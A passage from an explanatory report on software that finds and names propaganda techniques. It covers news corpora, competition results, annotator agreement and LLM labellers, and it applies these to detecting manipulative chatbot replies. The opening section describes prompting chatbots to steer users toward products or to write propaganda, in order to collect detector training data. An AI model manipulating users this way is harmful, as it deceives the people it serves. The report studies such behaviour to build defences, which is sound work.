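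A developer could collect labelled chatbot replies in much the same way, using two system prompts (the hidden instructions that an operator gives a chatbot). One instructs the chatbot to steer users towards a product, and the other instructs it to give balanced advice. The developer labels every reply produced under the first prompt "manipulative" and every reply produced under the second "honest". This takes an afternoon and can yield a hundred thousand examples.

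Many of the labels may be wrong, because a chatbot told to manipulate doesn't do so in every reply. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three language models to write articles under a propaganda prompt and a neutral one, then checked the results with a detector trained partly on QProp articles that they had relabelled by hand. The prompt was a good guide for GPT-4o, with the detector flagging 99% of the articles from the propaganda prompt and none from the neutral one. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 77% and 14%. For Mistral Small 3, the detector flagged a quarter of the articles from the neutral prompt.

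Even with accurate labels, the detector could learn features unrelated to manipulation. If the manipulative replies come from one model and the honest replies from another, it may learn to tell the models apart by how often they use bullet points. If they come from the same model, it may learn the name of the product in the first prompt, or that one prompt happens to produce longer answers. Randomly splitting the replies into training and test sets would hide these errors, just as it does with news outlets.

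The developer can reduce the risk by asking the same models the same user questions under both kinds of prompt, and by writing many different prompts of each kind. The test set should contain only prompts and models absent from the training data, with labels from people who have read the replies. The developer can also adapt Zhou and colleagues' shuffling test by assigning the labels "manipulative" and "honest" to the prompts at random. If the detector scores nearly as well with the random labels, its original score is weak evidence that it detects manipulation.

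## How well can software find and name techniques in English news?

Since 2019, researchers have had people mark the techniques phrase by phrase in a few hundred English news articles, rather than label the articles by outlet, and have trained software on the results. When a phrase is already marked, the best systems name its technique correctly nearly two times in three. Finding the phrase is harder, and systems that do both still miss or mislabel most of the techniques.

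### The 2019 corpus

Da San Martino and colleagues considered having members of the public label their news corpus, but in early trials people seldom recognised propaganda that matched their own views. The team instead used a company of professional annotators, who spent 395 hours on 451 articles and marked 7,485 instances of techniques. Two annotators read each article separately, often marking different phrases, and then met with a third person to settle the final labels.

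Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check considers propagandist supplied 372 of the articles, and one website, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133. Scores on this corpus therefore reflect how well software works on partisan websites much more than on ordinary newspapers.

The team started from BERT, the forerunner of RoBERTa. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in that sentence. The team added a final layer that labels each token with one of the 18 techniques or "none". They then fine-tuned the whole network, which means they trained it further, on the marked articles.

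They also built a "multi-granularity network", which first estimates whether a sentence contains any technique, then converts that estimate into a weight and multiplies the scores of every token in the sentence by it. If the weight is zero, the network marks nothing in that sentence. This makes a strong word in an otherwise neutral sentence less likely to cause a false alarm.

| F1 on the 2019 corpus | Finding spans | Finding and naming | Flagging sentences |
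|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Multi-granularity network | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The new design helped a little by raising precision on spans and recall on sentences. That gain is much smaller than the drop from the first column to the second, where a system gets no credit for marking exactly the right phrase if it picks the wrong technique. The sentence scores are higher, but flagging every sentence would have scored 0.39.

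### The first competition

Later in 2019 the same group ran a competition at NLP4IF, a workshop on language processing and internet freedom. It had two tasks on a slightly larger version of the corpus, to find and name every technique, and to flag each sentence that contained one (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, 2019, *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection*).

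Newspeak, the team that won the harder task, reached an F1 of 0.2488 (24.88 on the 100-point scale some papers use), with a precision of 0.29 and a recall of 0.22. The team fine-tuned BERT on one sentence at a time and repeated examples of the rarest techniques during training, which proved crucial to its score. Most other teams scored far lower, and only three came within 0.11 of newspeak's F1.

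The best F1 on the sentence task was 0.63. The organisers' baseline, a classifier that used only sentence length, reached 0.43. Longer sentences have more room for a technique, so length alone is a useful clue. The same would be true of chatbot replies, and anyone testing a detector on them should check how much of its score comes from flagging long replies.

*Understanding BERT Performance in Propaganda Analysis* (Hua, 2019), from the third-placed team on that task, reports that a fine-tuned BERT with an F1 of 0.62 may label opinion pieces as propaganda and could not tell an article that quotes propaganda from one that uses it. The annotators' handbook for the 2023 competition later drew this distinction with examples about Vladimir Putin, but a classifier has to learn it from the data. A classifier that hasn't learned it would also wrongly flag a chatbot that summarises a demagogue's speech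 at a user's request.

### Splitting the task in two

The organisers separated finding techniques from naming them for SemEval-2020 Task 11 because scores for doing both together were so low. They also cut the list of techniques to 14. Da San Martino and colleagues report that 250 teams signed up and 44 submitted results.

The data consisted of 536 articles published between mid-2017 and early 2019 by 13 propagandist outlets and 36 others. Six professional annotators marked 8,981 snippets in them, about 17 per article. The articles for training and development (tuning the systems) came from the 2019 corpus, and the 90 test articles were new.

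The organisers provided the gold spans only for the naming step. They released that step's test data after the finding step had closed, because the marked spans were the answers to the finding step.

### Partial credit for spans

To give partial credit for overlap, the organisers adapted a measure from plagiarism detection. For precision, they count the characters in each predicted span that overlap with gold spans, divide by the length of the prediction, and average over all predictions. For recall, they divide the overlap by the length of each gold span and average over the gold spans.

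Suppose the gold spans cover characters 0–9 and 20–39 of an article, which makes them 10 and 20 characters long. A detector returns a single span covering characters 0–29.

- The prediction is 30 characters long and overlaps the gold spans by 10 + 10 = 20 characters, so precision is 20/30, or 0.67.
- The prediction covers all of the first gold span and half of the second, so recall is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75.
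- F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 0.75 / (0.67 + 0.75), or 0.71.

These formulas follow the 2019 corpus paper. The 2020 paper prints the two denominators swapped, so its precision formula divides by the lengths of the gold spans. For this prediction, that gives 10/10 + 10/20 = 1.5, but precision cannot exceed 1.

The measure gives every span equal weight, regardless of length, and penalizes marking too much text. A detector that highlighted a whole article as one span would have perfect recall, but its precision would equal only the share of the text that the annotators had marked. One system in the competition that tended to mark too much had a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.17, for an F1 of 0.28.

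### The results

After the competition, the organisers found a bug in their scoring software. They ask others to cite the corrected scores, which differ little from the official ones.

| Step | Winner | Official F1 | Corrected F1 | Baseline, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span identification | Hitachi | 0.5155 | 0.5174 | 0.0032 |
| Technique classification, gold spans supplied | ApplicaAI | 0.6207 | 0.6374 | 0.2520 |

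Hitachi's system found spans with a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.48. If ApplicaAI's system could name the techniques in those spans as accurately as it did in spans marked by human annotators, the two systems together would label about three in ten techniques correctly.

Comparing teams' scores with the baselines doesn't show whether span identification or technique classification is harder, because the span baseline was much easier to beat. It marked text at random, which almost never works. The technique baseline used the length of the marked phrase, which is a good clue because loaded language is typically a word or two, while an appeal to authority runs to a sentence. The organisers nevertheless conclude that classification was harder, because every team beat the baseline for spans and some failed to beat the one for techniques.

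A better baseline for naming techniques is a program that always gives the same answer. Loaded language makes up about a third of the 2019 corpus, so always answering "loaded language" would be right about a third of the time on that data. ApplicaAI's overall score of 0.64 is well above this, but its results for individual techniques are very uneven.

### How the winning systems worked

Nearly all the leading systems used transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT and RoBERTa. A transformer builds its representation of each token from the tokens around it, so "killing" gets different numbers in "killing time" and "killing civilians". The teams added different things to their transformers.

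Hitachi treated span identification as a tagging problem. Its software tags each token B for the beginning of a span, I for inside one, or O for outside. In "how stupid and petty things have become", the correct tags are O for "how", B for "stupid", I for "and" and "petty", and O for the rest. A final layer, called a conditional random field, scores the whole sequence of tags at once, which discourages inconsistent sequences such as an I directly after an O.

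Hitachi also gave its network each token's part of speech and whether the token was part of a name. The network learned to tag spans, predict the technique for each token, and predict whether the sentence contained any technique, all at the same time. The team trained versions based on six language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and combined their outputs to form an ensemble.

ApplicaAI, which came second at finding spans and first at naming the techniques in them, used self-training to try to get around the shortage of labelled text. It trained a RoBERTa tagger on the human labels, ran it on 500,000 unlabelled sentences, added the resulting labels to the training data as if they were correct, and trained again. For naming, it produced more examples in the same way, using its span finder and an early version of its classifier. Self-training gives a model far more text to learn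 from but can also reinforce its mistakes. ApplicaAI's final classifier combined models trained on the original data with one that was also trained on the machine-labelled text.

Context mattered for naming techniques too. ApplicaAI gave its classifier the surrounding sentence along with the marked phrase. Repetition requires more context than that, because a phrase is only a repetition if it appears elsewhere in the article. Several teams used separate rules for this technique, such as counting how often the phrase occurred or measuring how much of it also appeared in the rest of the article.

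Combining teams' outputs improved the scores further. A majority vote among the three best naming systems gave an F1 of 0.636, against 0.621 for the best single system before the correction. For spans, marking everything that any of the top two or three systems marked beat the best system alone. Keeping only what the top two both marked raised precision to 0.67 but missed many more techniques. A developer screening a chatbot before release might prefer to keep everything any system marks, while a designer of live warnings might prefer to keep only what both mark.

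Lei and Huang (2023), in *Discourse Structures Guided Fine-grained Propaganda Identification*, later improved both precision and recall by giving the software information about how sentences fit together. They had noticed that propaganda tends to appear in sentences that assign a cause to something or contrast with their neighbours, and in opinion and speculation about the future. They trained one model to recognise links between neighbouring sentences and another to recognise each sentence's role in the article, and the propaganda detector learned from both models' predictions.

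### How far to trust the scores

The test articles came from the same outlets as the training articles. Recognising the outlet helps a model less when people have labelled individual phrases, because it doesn't reveal which words to mark. But the model may still learn the insults and slogans that particular outlets use often. The official scores don't measure how well it would do on outlets missing from the training data.

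The test labels also differ from the others because at least three additional experts reviewed the test articles and adjusted the labels. These articles ended up with about 20 snippets each, compared with 14 in the development set. Hitachi's precision rose from 0.42 on the development articles to 0.56 on the test articles, while its recall fell from 0.62 to 0.48. This could be because the experts added techniques that the first annotators had missed, so more of the system's flags counted as correct and there were more techniques to find. If so, some of the "false" flags on the development set were real techniques. Alternatively, the test articles may simply have contained more propaganda.

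Teams could submit results on the development set as often as they liked and see their scores, which encouraged them to tune their systems to that set. The team that ranked first for spans on the development set, with a score of 0.53, finished 25th on the test set with 0.37.

The gap is larger in Patil, Singh and Agarwal (2020), *BPGC at SemEval-2020 Task 11*. Their tagger combined information about each token with information about its sentence and the article's title. On data the team had set aside for checking, it reached an F1 of 0.81 per token, compared with 0.34 for a version that looked only at tokens. On the official development articles, the extra information hardly helped, and the two versions scored 0.368 and 0.366 per span.

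Scores per token and per span aren't directly comparable, but the way the team split its data probably explains most of the gap. For the check, it set aside 5% of the tokens instead of whole articles. Almost all of those tokens came from sentences whose other words were in the training data, so a model that could see the sentence could remember that it contained propaganda. The equivalent mistake with chatbots would be to split the turns of a conversation between the training and test sets.

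### Language models as labellers

Fine-tuning requires thousands of labelled phrases, but a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can attempt the task from instructions alone. A typical prompt, from *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025), contains the name and definition of one technique and an instruction to list the phrases that use it. Other versions add an example or an instruction to explain the reasoning before answering.

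Early results depended heavily on how much detail researchers asked for. *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection* (Sprenkamp et al., 2023) tested five versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the SemEval-2020 articles. The models had to list the techniques in each article but not say where they were. GPT-4 did about as well as the best systems trained for the task. Listing techniques is much easier than marking where they occur, because a model needs to detect each technique only once and an article with 17 marked snippets gives it many chances to do so.

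Results were worse when the models had to find the phrases. NYU's *Large Language Models fall short in detecting propaganda* describes a 2024 workshop paper by Julia Jose and Rachel Greenstadt, who tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on six common techniques in online news. These models were among the most advanced at the time, but they struggled, and some techniques were especially hard for them to detect.

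In *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?*, Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam (2024) tested GPT-4 on 8,000 paragraphs from Arabic newspapers. Its performance fell as the task moved from deciding whether a paragraph was propagandistic to identifying the techniques and where they appeared. It performed much worse than models fine-tuned on the same data. The language may account for part of the gap, although GPT-4 also had trouble locating techniques in six other languages.

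The same team also varied how much help GPT-4 received. In Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam (2023), *Large Language Models for Propaganda Span Annotation*, the model played three roles on the Arabic data:

| Role | What GPT-4 received besides the text | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Instructions and the list of 23 techniques | Find and name everything |
| Selector | The techniques that three human annotators had noticed | Choose among them and mark the spans |
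| Consolidator | The annotators' spans and labels | Settle the final version |

GPT-4 came closer to the experts' labels as it received more help. A smaller model trained on the consolidator's labels scored only 13% lower on the team's own test set than one trained on the experts' labels. This suggests that a training set could be built more cheaply by having less experienced people find the techniques and a language model, instead of an expert, review their work. It is weaker evidence for using GPT-4 alone, because people had already found the techniques, which was the step GPT-4 did worst.

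Other researchers have used language models to label features of a sentence that might reveal a technique. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) describes a plan in which three people and GPT-4 label 350 sample sentences for features such as verb aspect, and the much cheaper GPT-3.5 labels the rest. If a classifier relies on such features, a reader can check the reason for its decision.

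### Prompted or fine-tuned?

Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar made the most recent comparison on the SemEval-2020 corpus in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (October 2026). They had models find and name techniques together. They also ran two of the leading 2020 systems, one from Hitachi and one from a team called aschern, which had come third at finding techniques and second at naming them.

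| System | Average F1 | Weighted average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2, fine-tuned | 0.235 | 0.266 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, prompt improved by GEPA | 0.233 | 0.278 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one example in the prompt | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-32B, using ReCoT | 0.200 | 0.211 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, instructions only | 0.187 | 0.184 |
| aschern (2020) | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| Hitachi (2020) | 0.093 | 0.118 |

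Macro F1 is the plain average across techniques, while the weighted average gives common techniques more influence. GEPA automatically rewrites a prompt to raise its score. Afroz and colleagues propose ReCoT, which has the model write out its reasoning before it marks any text. ReCoT keeps the reasoning that improved results on training articles and includes some of it in later prompts as examples.

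On this corpus, the best prompted model and the fine-tuned model perform about equally well. The prompt improved by GEPA beat the fine-tuned model on the weighted average, although Afroz and colleagues call the fine-tuned model an "upper bound". ReCoT did worse than GPT-4o-mini given a single example. ReCoT's advantage is that readers can see the reasoning that preceded each label, though that reasoning may not have caused the label.

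The table is less reliable as a measure of progress since 2020. Hitachi's score is oddly low for a system that came first at finding spans and third at naming them, so the rerun may not reproduce the full competition system. The scores also can't be compared with newspeak's 0.2488, because Afroz and colleagues use a different measure, which credits each prediction only for the gold span it matches best. In the worked example above, this lowers precision from 0.67 to 0.33 and F1 from 0.71 to 0.46 if only the overlapping characters count as a match.

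The models were also small, and much stronger ones were available by October 2026. The results show that a small language model with a carefully tuned prompt can match a fine-tuned one at finding and naming techniques together, but they don't show how well the strongest models can do or which of the two steps has improved. The experiments with GPT-4 suggest that finding was still the weaker step in 2024, since the model listed an article's techniques well but located them badly.

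Fine-tuning also clearly beat prompting on a second collection, 1,266 news articles about two major political events in India. The fine-tuned Mistral model had a weighted average of 0.538, against 0.362 for the best prompted model. If the training and test articles cover the same two events, the fine-tuned model could have learned names and slogans that appear in both sets, and its lead might shrink on a third event. It also had 3,126 marked phrases to learn from. A developer with no labelled chatbot replies can start with a prompted model, but would still need people to label some replies to measure how often it is wrong.

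## How far do human annotators agree?

Detectors are scored against labels that annotators settled on after discussion. In both of the main news corpora, agreement was low before that discussion, when annotators worked independently, even though most were experienced and had detailed instructions.

### Measuring agreement on spans

Annotators can disagree about whether a phrase contains a technique, where the span begins and ends, and which technique it is. Kappa suits tasks in which everyone labels the same fixed items, such as whole sentences, but here the annotators choose which spans to label, and their spans can overlap.

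Da San Martino and colleagues chose gamma for their 2019 corpus because it covers both spans and labels and can handle overlaps. Gamma pairs each span from one annotator with at most one span from the other. Each pair has a cost that depends on how different the two spans are, and a span left without a partner costs 1. Suppose one annotator marks "stupid and petty", which is 16 characters long, and the other marks only "stupid", which is 6. In the standard version, the cost of the difference in position is

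((gap between starts + gap between ends) / sum of lengths)² = ((0 + 10) / (16 + 6))² = 0.21.

If the annotators also chose different techniques, that can add up to 1, for a total of 1.21. Leaving both spans unpaired would cost 2, so the software keeps the pair. It looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total cost, then does the same with randomly rearranged annotations to estimate the cost that chance would produce. The formula is

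γ = 1 − observed cost / cost expected by chance.

The scale works like alpha's. Researchers can leave out the cost of different labels to measure agreement on spans alone.

### The 2019 corpus

In a trial run, four annotators labelled six articles independently. Their agreement, measured by gamma, was 0.34 for spans alone and 0.31 when the techniques had to match too. Da San Martino and colleagues note that gamma tends to understate agreement, but they still considered these figures low, so they added meetings where each pair of annotators settled the final labels with a consolidator.

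| Gamma | Spans only | Spans and techniques |
|---|---|---|
| First pair of annotators, before meeting | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Second pair of annotators, before meeting | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Each annotator against the final labels | 0.42 to 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.74 |

The last row compares annotators with labels they had helped to choose, so it doesn't show that two people would label a new article alike. Jose and colleagues, who trained a detector on this corpus, however, describe agreement as rising after consolidation. The average gamma of 0.6 in the 2020 competition paper also measures agreement with the final labels.

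Requiring the techniques to match lowered agreement between annotators by only 0.06. Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that annotators seldom gave the same phrase different names, and that more often one of them had missed it. Annotators marked 11,122 instances that their partner had not, and 5,921 of these (53%) made it into the final labels. The share varied from 31% for one annotator to 70% for another. The finished corpus has 7,485 instances, so if both counts treat instances the same way, about four in five were noticed by only one of the two annotators. Noticing a technique seems to be harder for people than naming it, as it is for software.

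Annotators agree much better about whole articles than about individual techniques. Jose and colleagues had three experts judge whether each of 500 news articles was propaganda, with a kappa of 0.86. On 200 articles written by Llama 3.1, alpha was 0.83 for whole articles but lower for individual techniques, especially doubt and exaggeration. Some of the Llama articles came from a prompt that asked for propaganda, so they may have been unusually clear cases. Even so, a developer who only wants to flag chatbot replies for review could probably get more reliable labels by asking annotators to judge each reply as a whole.

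### Forty annotators and 60 pages of rules

For the much larger 2023 corpus, Stefanovitch and Piskorski report that about 40 annotators marked some 37,000 spans in about 1,600 articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. Most of the annotators were media analysts or language researchers, and about 80% had labelled news-like texts before. They read 60 pages of guidelines, took an online multiple-choice course and practised on sample articles. At least two people labelled each article, and every week the organisers sent each pair a report on possible conflicts between their labels.

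Krippendorff's alpha was 0.342, about half the usual minimum of 0.667. It is on a different scale from the gammas for the 2019 corpus, so comparing them doesn't show which group agreed more. Stefanovitch and Piskorski stress that they measured alpha before the labels were consolidated. They think it reflects how hard the labels were to settle more than the quality of the final ones.

Piskorski and colleagues then ranked the annotators by how well they matched the final labels and divided them into a stronger and a weaker half. Alpha was 0.415 within the stronger half and 0.250 within the weaker one, though some difference was to be expected given how they were ranked. The highest figure, 0.588, came from the two curators for Italian, the only language with more than one. Curators were experienced annotators who led the consolidation meetings. The organisers had used agreement scores to choose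 them, so 0.588, though still below 0.667, is probably close to the best they could have expected from this group.

Stefanovitch and Piskorski also divided the annotators into two halves by average kappa and measured how often annotators disagreed about each technique. The column for all annotators includes pairs with one member from each half, so its figures need not lie between those for the two halves.

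| Share of labels in dispute | All annotators | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Name calling or labelling | 0.081 | 0.096 | 0.315 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.158 |
| False dilemma or no choice | 0.400 | 0.154 | 1.00 |
| Casting doubt | 0.426 | 0.286 | 0.456 |
| Repetition | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Red herring | 0.500 | 0.600 | 1.00 |

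Comparing the stronger and weaker halves of the annotators suggests different remedies for different techniques. The stronger half understood false dilemmas well, so more training would probably help the others. Repetition caused more disagreement within the stronger half than within the weaker one, which Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute to the label, because it combines two very different definitions. Some of these figures are simple fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 and 1, so they probably come from only a handful of cases.

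These figures leave out the main source of disagreement in the 2019 corpus, which is whether to mark a passage at all. They cover only passages that both annotators marked in almost the same place, with lengths within 10% of each other. If one annotator marked 50 loaded phrases, the other marked only ten of them, and both called all ten "loaded language", the measured disagreement would be zero. The 0.042 for loaded language means only that two people who mark the same words rarely dispute this label.

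The ranking also changes from one collection to another. Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, measured agreement on 20 types of fallacy in Italian tweets, using a version of gamma that can be calculated for each type. Doubt had the highest agreement, at 0.71, and loaded language had the fourth lowest, at 0.44. Stefanovitch and Piskorski used different texts, definitions and measures, and their rates aren't corrected for chance, which favours common labels such as loaded language. A developer therefore can't assume that a technique people label consistently in news will be as easy to label in chatbot replies.

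### Why they disagreed

Throughout the project, Stefanovitch and Piskorski talked with annotators and curators about the disagreements. They conclude that most arose because people departed from the guidelines, for example by using outside knowledge or checking facts, and that subjective perception played a smaller part.

Some annotators also had trouble with justifications because they considered whether the person cited really was an authority, or whether they themselves shared the value the writer appealed to. Neither matters under the guidelines. Others missed appeals phrased negatively. For example, arguing against a policy because nobody supports it is also an appeal to popularity.

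Not all disagreements were mistakes. When the organisers compared languages, they found that people from different cultures disagreed about whether some expressions were emotionally loaded. Some labels were hard even for the best annotators, and the organisers' own curators, who knew the rules as well as anyone, reached an agreement of only 0.588. The organisers' claim that most disagreements broke the rules is based on their impressions from meetings, and they give no count of disagreements by cause.

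In a project of this size, ordinary agreement scores are also limited because they can only compare annotators who labelled the same articles. Stefanovitch and Piskorski propose a measure called Holistic IAA (inter-annotator agreement) to compare the rest. Software searches the whole corpus for passages with similar meanings, in any language, and counts how often they have the same label. This comparison showed, for example, that annotators had labelled the word for "fascists" as loaded language in Italian, name calling in Polish and repetition in Russian.

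Holistic IAA is useful for finding passages to check, but less so for judging annotators. Its ranking of annotators had a correlation of 0.80 with kappa's when both measures used the same articles. The correlation fell to 0.20 when Holistic IAA used articles that the annotators had not both labelled, which is the situation it was designed for. In a manual check of 502 apparent conflicts, 237 were pairs of passages with unrelated meanings.

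### Agreement and correctness

Two annotators can agree and both be wrong. Finding out how much this matters requires checking the labels against a better standard than the annotators' own judgment.

*Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) describes how an expert checked annotators' work in a project on 22 persuasion techniques in memes. Two annotators labelled each meme and then settled the final labels with a consolidator. Every week, an expert in argumentation and persuasion relabelled about 100 of the finished memes, 1,661 in all, and discussed the errors with the team.

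Bassi and colleagues tested whether the larger of two annotation teams matched the expert's labels more closely in sessions where its annotators agreed more. The correlations were low and not statistically significant, but with only about a dozen sessions, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The evidence that discussion helped is stronger. Individual annotators agreed with the expert at a kappa of 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the session, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for the consolidated labels. Low initial agreement therefore doesn't make the final labels worthless, but they still differed considerably from the expert's.

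Bassi and colleagues sorted the remaining errors into three kinds:

| Error in the consolidated labels | Number |
|---|---|
| Missed a technique that the expert found | 1,102 |
| Marked a technique that the expert considered absent | 706 |
| Gave the right words the wrong technique | 193 |

More than half were omissions, as one might expect. In a consolidation meeting, annotators can easily settle a disagreement over a phrase that only one of them marked, but they have no prompt to discuss a phrase that both overlooked.

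The expert's feedback seemed to help most with wrongly added labels. These errors rose sharply in certain sessions, especially for loaded language, repetition and clichés that cut off discussion, but soon fell after the expert explained the problem. Omissions stayed common across many sessions and techniques. Bassi and colleagues suggest that annotators add wrong labels because they misunderstand a definition, which feedback can correct, but miss techniques because they are overloaded or inattentive, or because they read the meme differently.

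The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The expert could also be wrong, and the team checked only a sample of the expert's labels, informally. The annotators may have had defensible reasons for not labeling some of the 1,102 "missed" techniques.

### Does agreement limit accuracy?

Software can match human labels better than people match each other's, though many researchers assume it can't. If they were right, low agreement between annotators would explain much of the poor performance of detectors and leave little room for improvement. A simple example shows why the assumption is wrong.

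Suppose Ana and Ben each mark 100 spans in the same articles, and 40 of the spans are identical. Ana's F1 depends heavily on which labels count as correct.

| Labels that count as correct | Number of spans | Ana's precision | Ana's recall | Ana's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's | 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Only those that both marked | 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| The shared spans and half of the others | 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
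| Everything that either marked | 160 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Ben's scores are the same. The third row is closest to the 2019 corpus, where the final labels included 53% of the instances that only one annotator had marked. Two people whose F1 against each other is 0.40 can therefore score far higher against the labels they later agree on, and in principle so can a detector.

But Ana's score of 0.70 is not a fair target for a detector, because she helped choose the labels. A third annotator who had not been at the meeting would be a better comparison, and would probably score lower. Developers who report a detector's accuracy on chatbot replies could compare it with that kind of annotator's score to see how much of the shortfall is due to the software.

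Software can also beat human agreement by making fewer careless mistakes. Suppose two annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A program that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time. Its training data doesn't have to be perfect, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) ran a wide range of simulations and found that a model can exceed human agreement, and is especially likely to when annotators make random errors and apply different standards.

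But a model that scores above the human level isn't necessarily better than people. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that such a model may have learned the noise in its dataset. If the same annotators labelled the training and test articles and tended to overlook slogans, a model could raise its score by overlooking them too. This resembles the outlet shortcut, and researchers can look for it in a similar way, by having new people label the test articles.

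Annotators' omissions also lower the scores of detectors that work well. Suppose that all of Ana's and Ben's spans are genuine techniques. Ben found 40 of the 100 that Ana found. If he was just as likely to find any other technique, his 100 spans are 40% of the total, so the articles contain 250 techniques. A perfect detector would mark all 250, but its precision would be only 0.64 even when scored against the 160 that Ana and Ben found between them. This method, which ecologists also use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, gives a rough estimate because some techniques are easier to spot than others. Both annotators tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number of omissions could be even higher.

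Agreement is still a rough guide to which techniques software will detect poorly. Stefanovitch and Piskorski found that, with a few exceptions, classifiers had the highest F1 on the techniques people labelled most consistently. One exception was casting doubt, which classifiers identified comparatively well even though annotators often disagreed about it, partly because it tends to occur as part of another technique.

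### Mistakes and different readings

Consolidation gives every phrase one final label, which makes sense if disagreements are mistakes. But two careful annotators can also understand a text differently. If a chatbot tells a user that "most doctors would advise against this", one annotator might see an appeal to authority, while another might see a plain report of medical opinion. The right label depends on whether the chatbot is using the doctors' standing to persuade. Annotators of dialogue and chatbot replies regularly face such choices.

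Ramponi and colleagues tried to remove annotators' mistakes while keeping their differences in interpretation. Two experts labelled 1,440 tweets about migration, climate change and public health in five rounds. After each round, they discussed every difference and corrected those that came from errors or lapses of attention. Where they still disagreed, each kept their own labels. The work took about 380 hours and produced 11,064 labelled spans.

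Gamma for spans stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 after discussion in every round, and was 0.62 in the final collection. With the techniques included, it was 0.54. If all disagreements were mistakes, discussion should have brought agreement close to 1. Agreement before discussion improved over the rounds, so practice and clearer guidelines helped, but they did not eliminate disagreement. With only two annotators, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the text and how much from these particular people.

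Keeping both annotators' labels changes how researchers train and score a detector. Ramponi and colleagues trained models to predict each annotator's labels separately, then averaged the scores against the two sets. The best model reached an F1 of 0.33 at finding and naming the 20 fallacies. Giving half credit for labels close to the annotator's in the team's hierarchy of fallacies raised this to 0.37.

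A system that returns only one set of labels cannot fully match two annotators when they disagree. In Ana and Ben's example, a system that copied Ana's labels would score 1.00 against hers and 0.40 against Ben's, for an average of 0.70. A system that marked everything either of them marked would score 0.77 against each. Averaging the scores therefore rewards flagging whatever at least one reader might object to.

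*FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a later competition on the same tweets, with one task for whole posts and another for spans. The organisers gave teams both annotators' labels instead of a single merged version.

*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, a paper from October 2026, tries to separate annotators' mistakes from differences in interpretation after the labelling is finished. Enthymemes are arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unstated, so readers often disagree about whether one is present. The paper uses a dataset with five sets of labels and looks for votes that are unusual for the person who cast them. If an annotator almost always marks a certain kind of sentence but skips one, the omission is more likely to be a slip than an opinion. The proposed measure checks whether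 a model's errors fall on such votes, because F1 underestimates a model that mostly disagrees with probable slips.

This method can't identify a mistake that an annotator makes every time. Someone who has misunderstood "appeal to popularity" will misapply it consistently, and the votes will look like a settled opinion. The only way to discover the misunderstanding is to ask for reasons, as Ramponi and colleagues' annotators did in their discussions.

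Discussion is also the best way to interpret a phrase that only one person marked, because the labels don't show whether the other annotator rejected the phrase or never noticed it. A developer building a set of labelled chatbot replies can show each annotator the phrases that only the other one marked and ask for a decision on each. If the annotator accepts the label, they had probably missed the phrase. If they reject it and can explain why, the developer has a reason to keep both answers.

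## Why are rare techniques so often missed?

A detector can miss every straw man in a collection and still get a respectable overall score, because straw men are so rare. In the 2019 news corpus, annotators marked loaded language 170 times as often as straw man. Loaded language and name calling make up half of all instances, and the 11 least common techniques make up 14%. The SemEval-2020 data is similar, and loaded language appears about twice as often as name calling, the second most common technique.

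Jose and colleagues responded by training their detector on only six techniques, which make up about 75% of the instances in the 2019 corpus. They chose these techniques for their frequency but skipped repetition, the third most common, because their software processes one sentence at a time. Some of the techniques they dropped had as few as 15 examples.

### Scores for single techniques

ApplicaAI, the best team at naming techniques in the 2020 competition, had an overall F1 of 0.64. The table shows its corrected score on each technique and how many examples of it were in the 2019 corpus, which supplied the training and development articles.

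| Technique | Examples in the 2019 corpus | ApplicaAI's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 2,547 | 0.78 |
| Name calling or labelling | 1,294 | 0.76 |
| Repetition | 767 | 0.59 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 571 | 0.37 |
| Casting doubt | 562 | 0.56 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 367 | 0.47 |
| Flag-waving | 330 | 0.70 |
| Causal oversimplification | 233 | 0.23 |
| Slogans | 172 | 0.59 |
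| Appeal to authority | 169 | 0.48 |
| Whataboutism, straw man and red herring | 139 | 0.28 |
| False dilemma | 134 | 0.51 |
| Conversation killer | 95 | 0.39 |
| Bandwagon and *reductio ad Hitlerum* | 83 | 0.08 |

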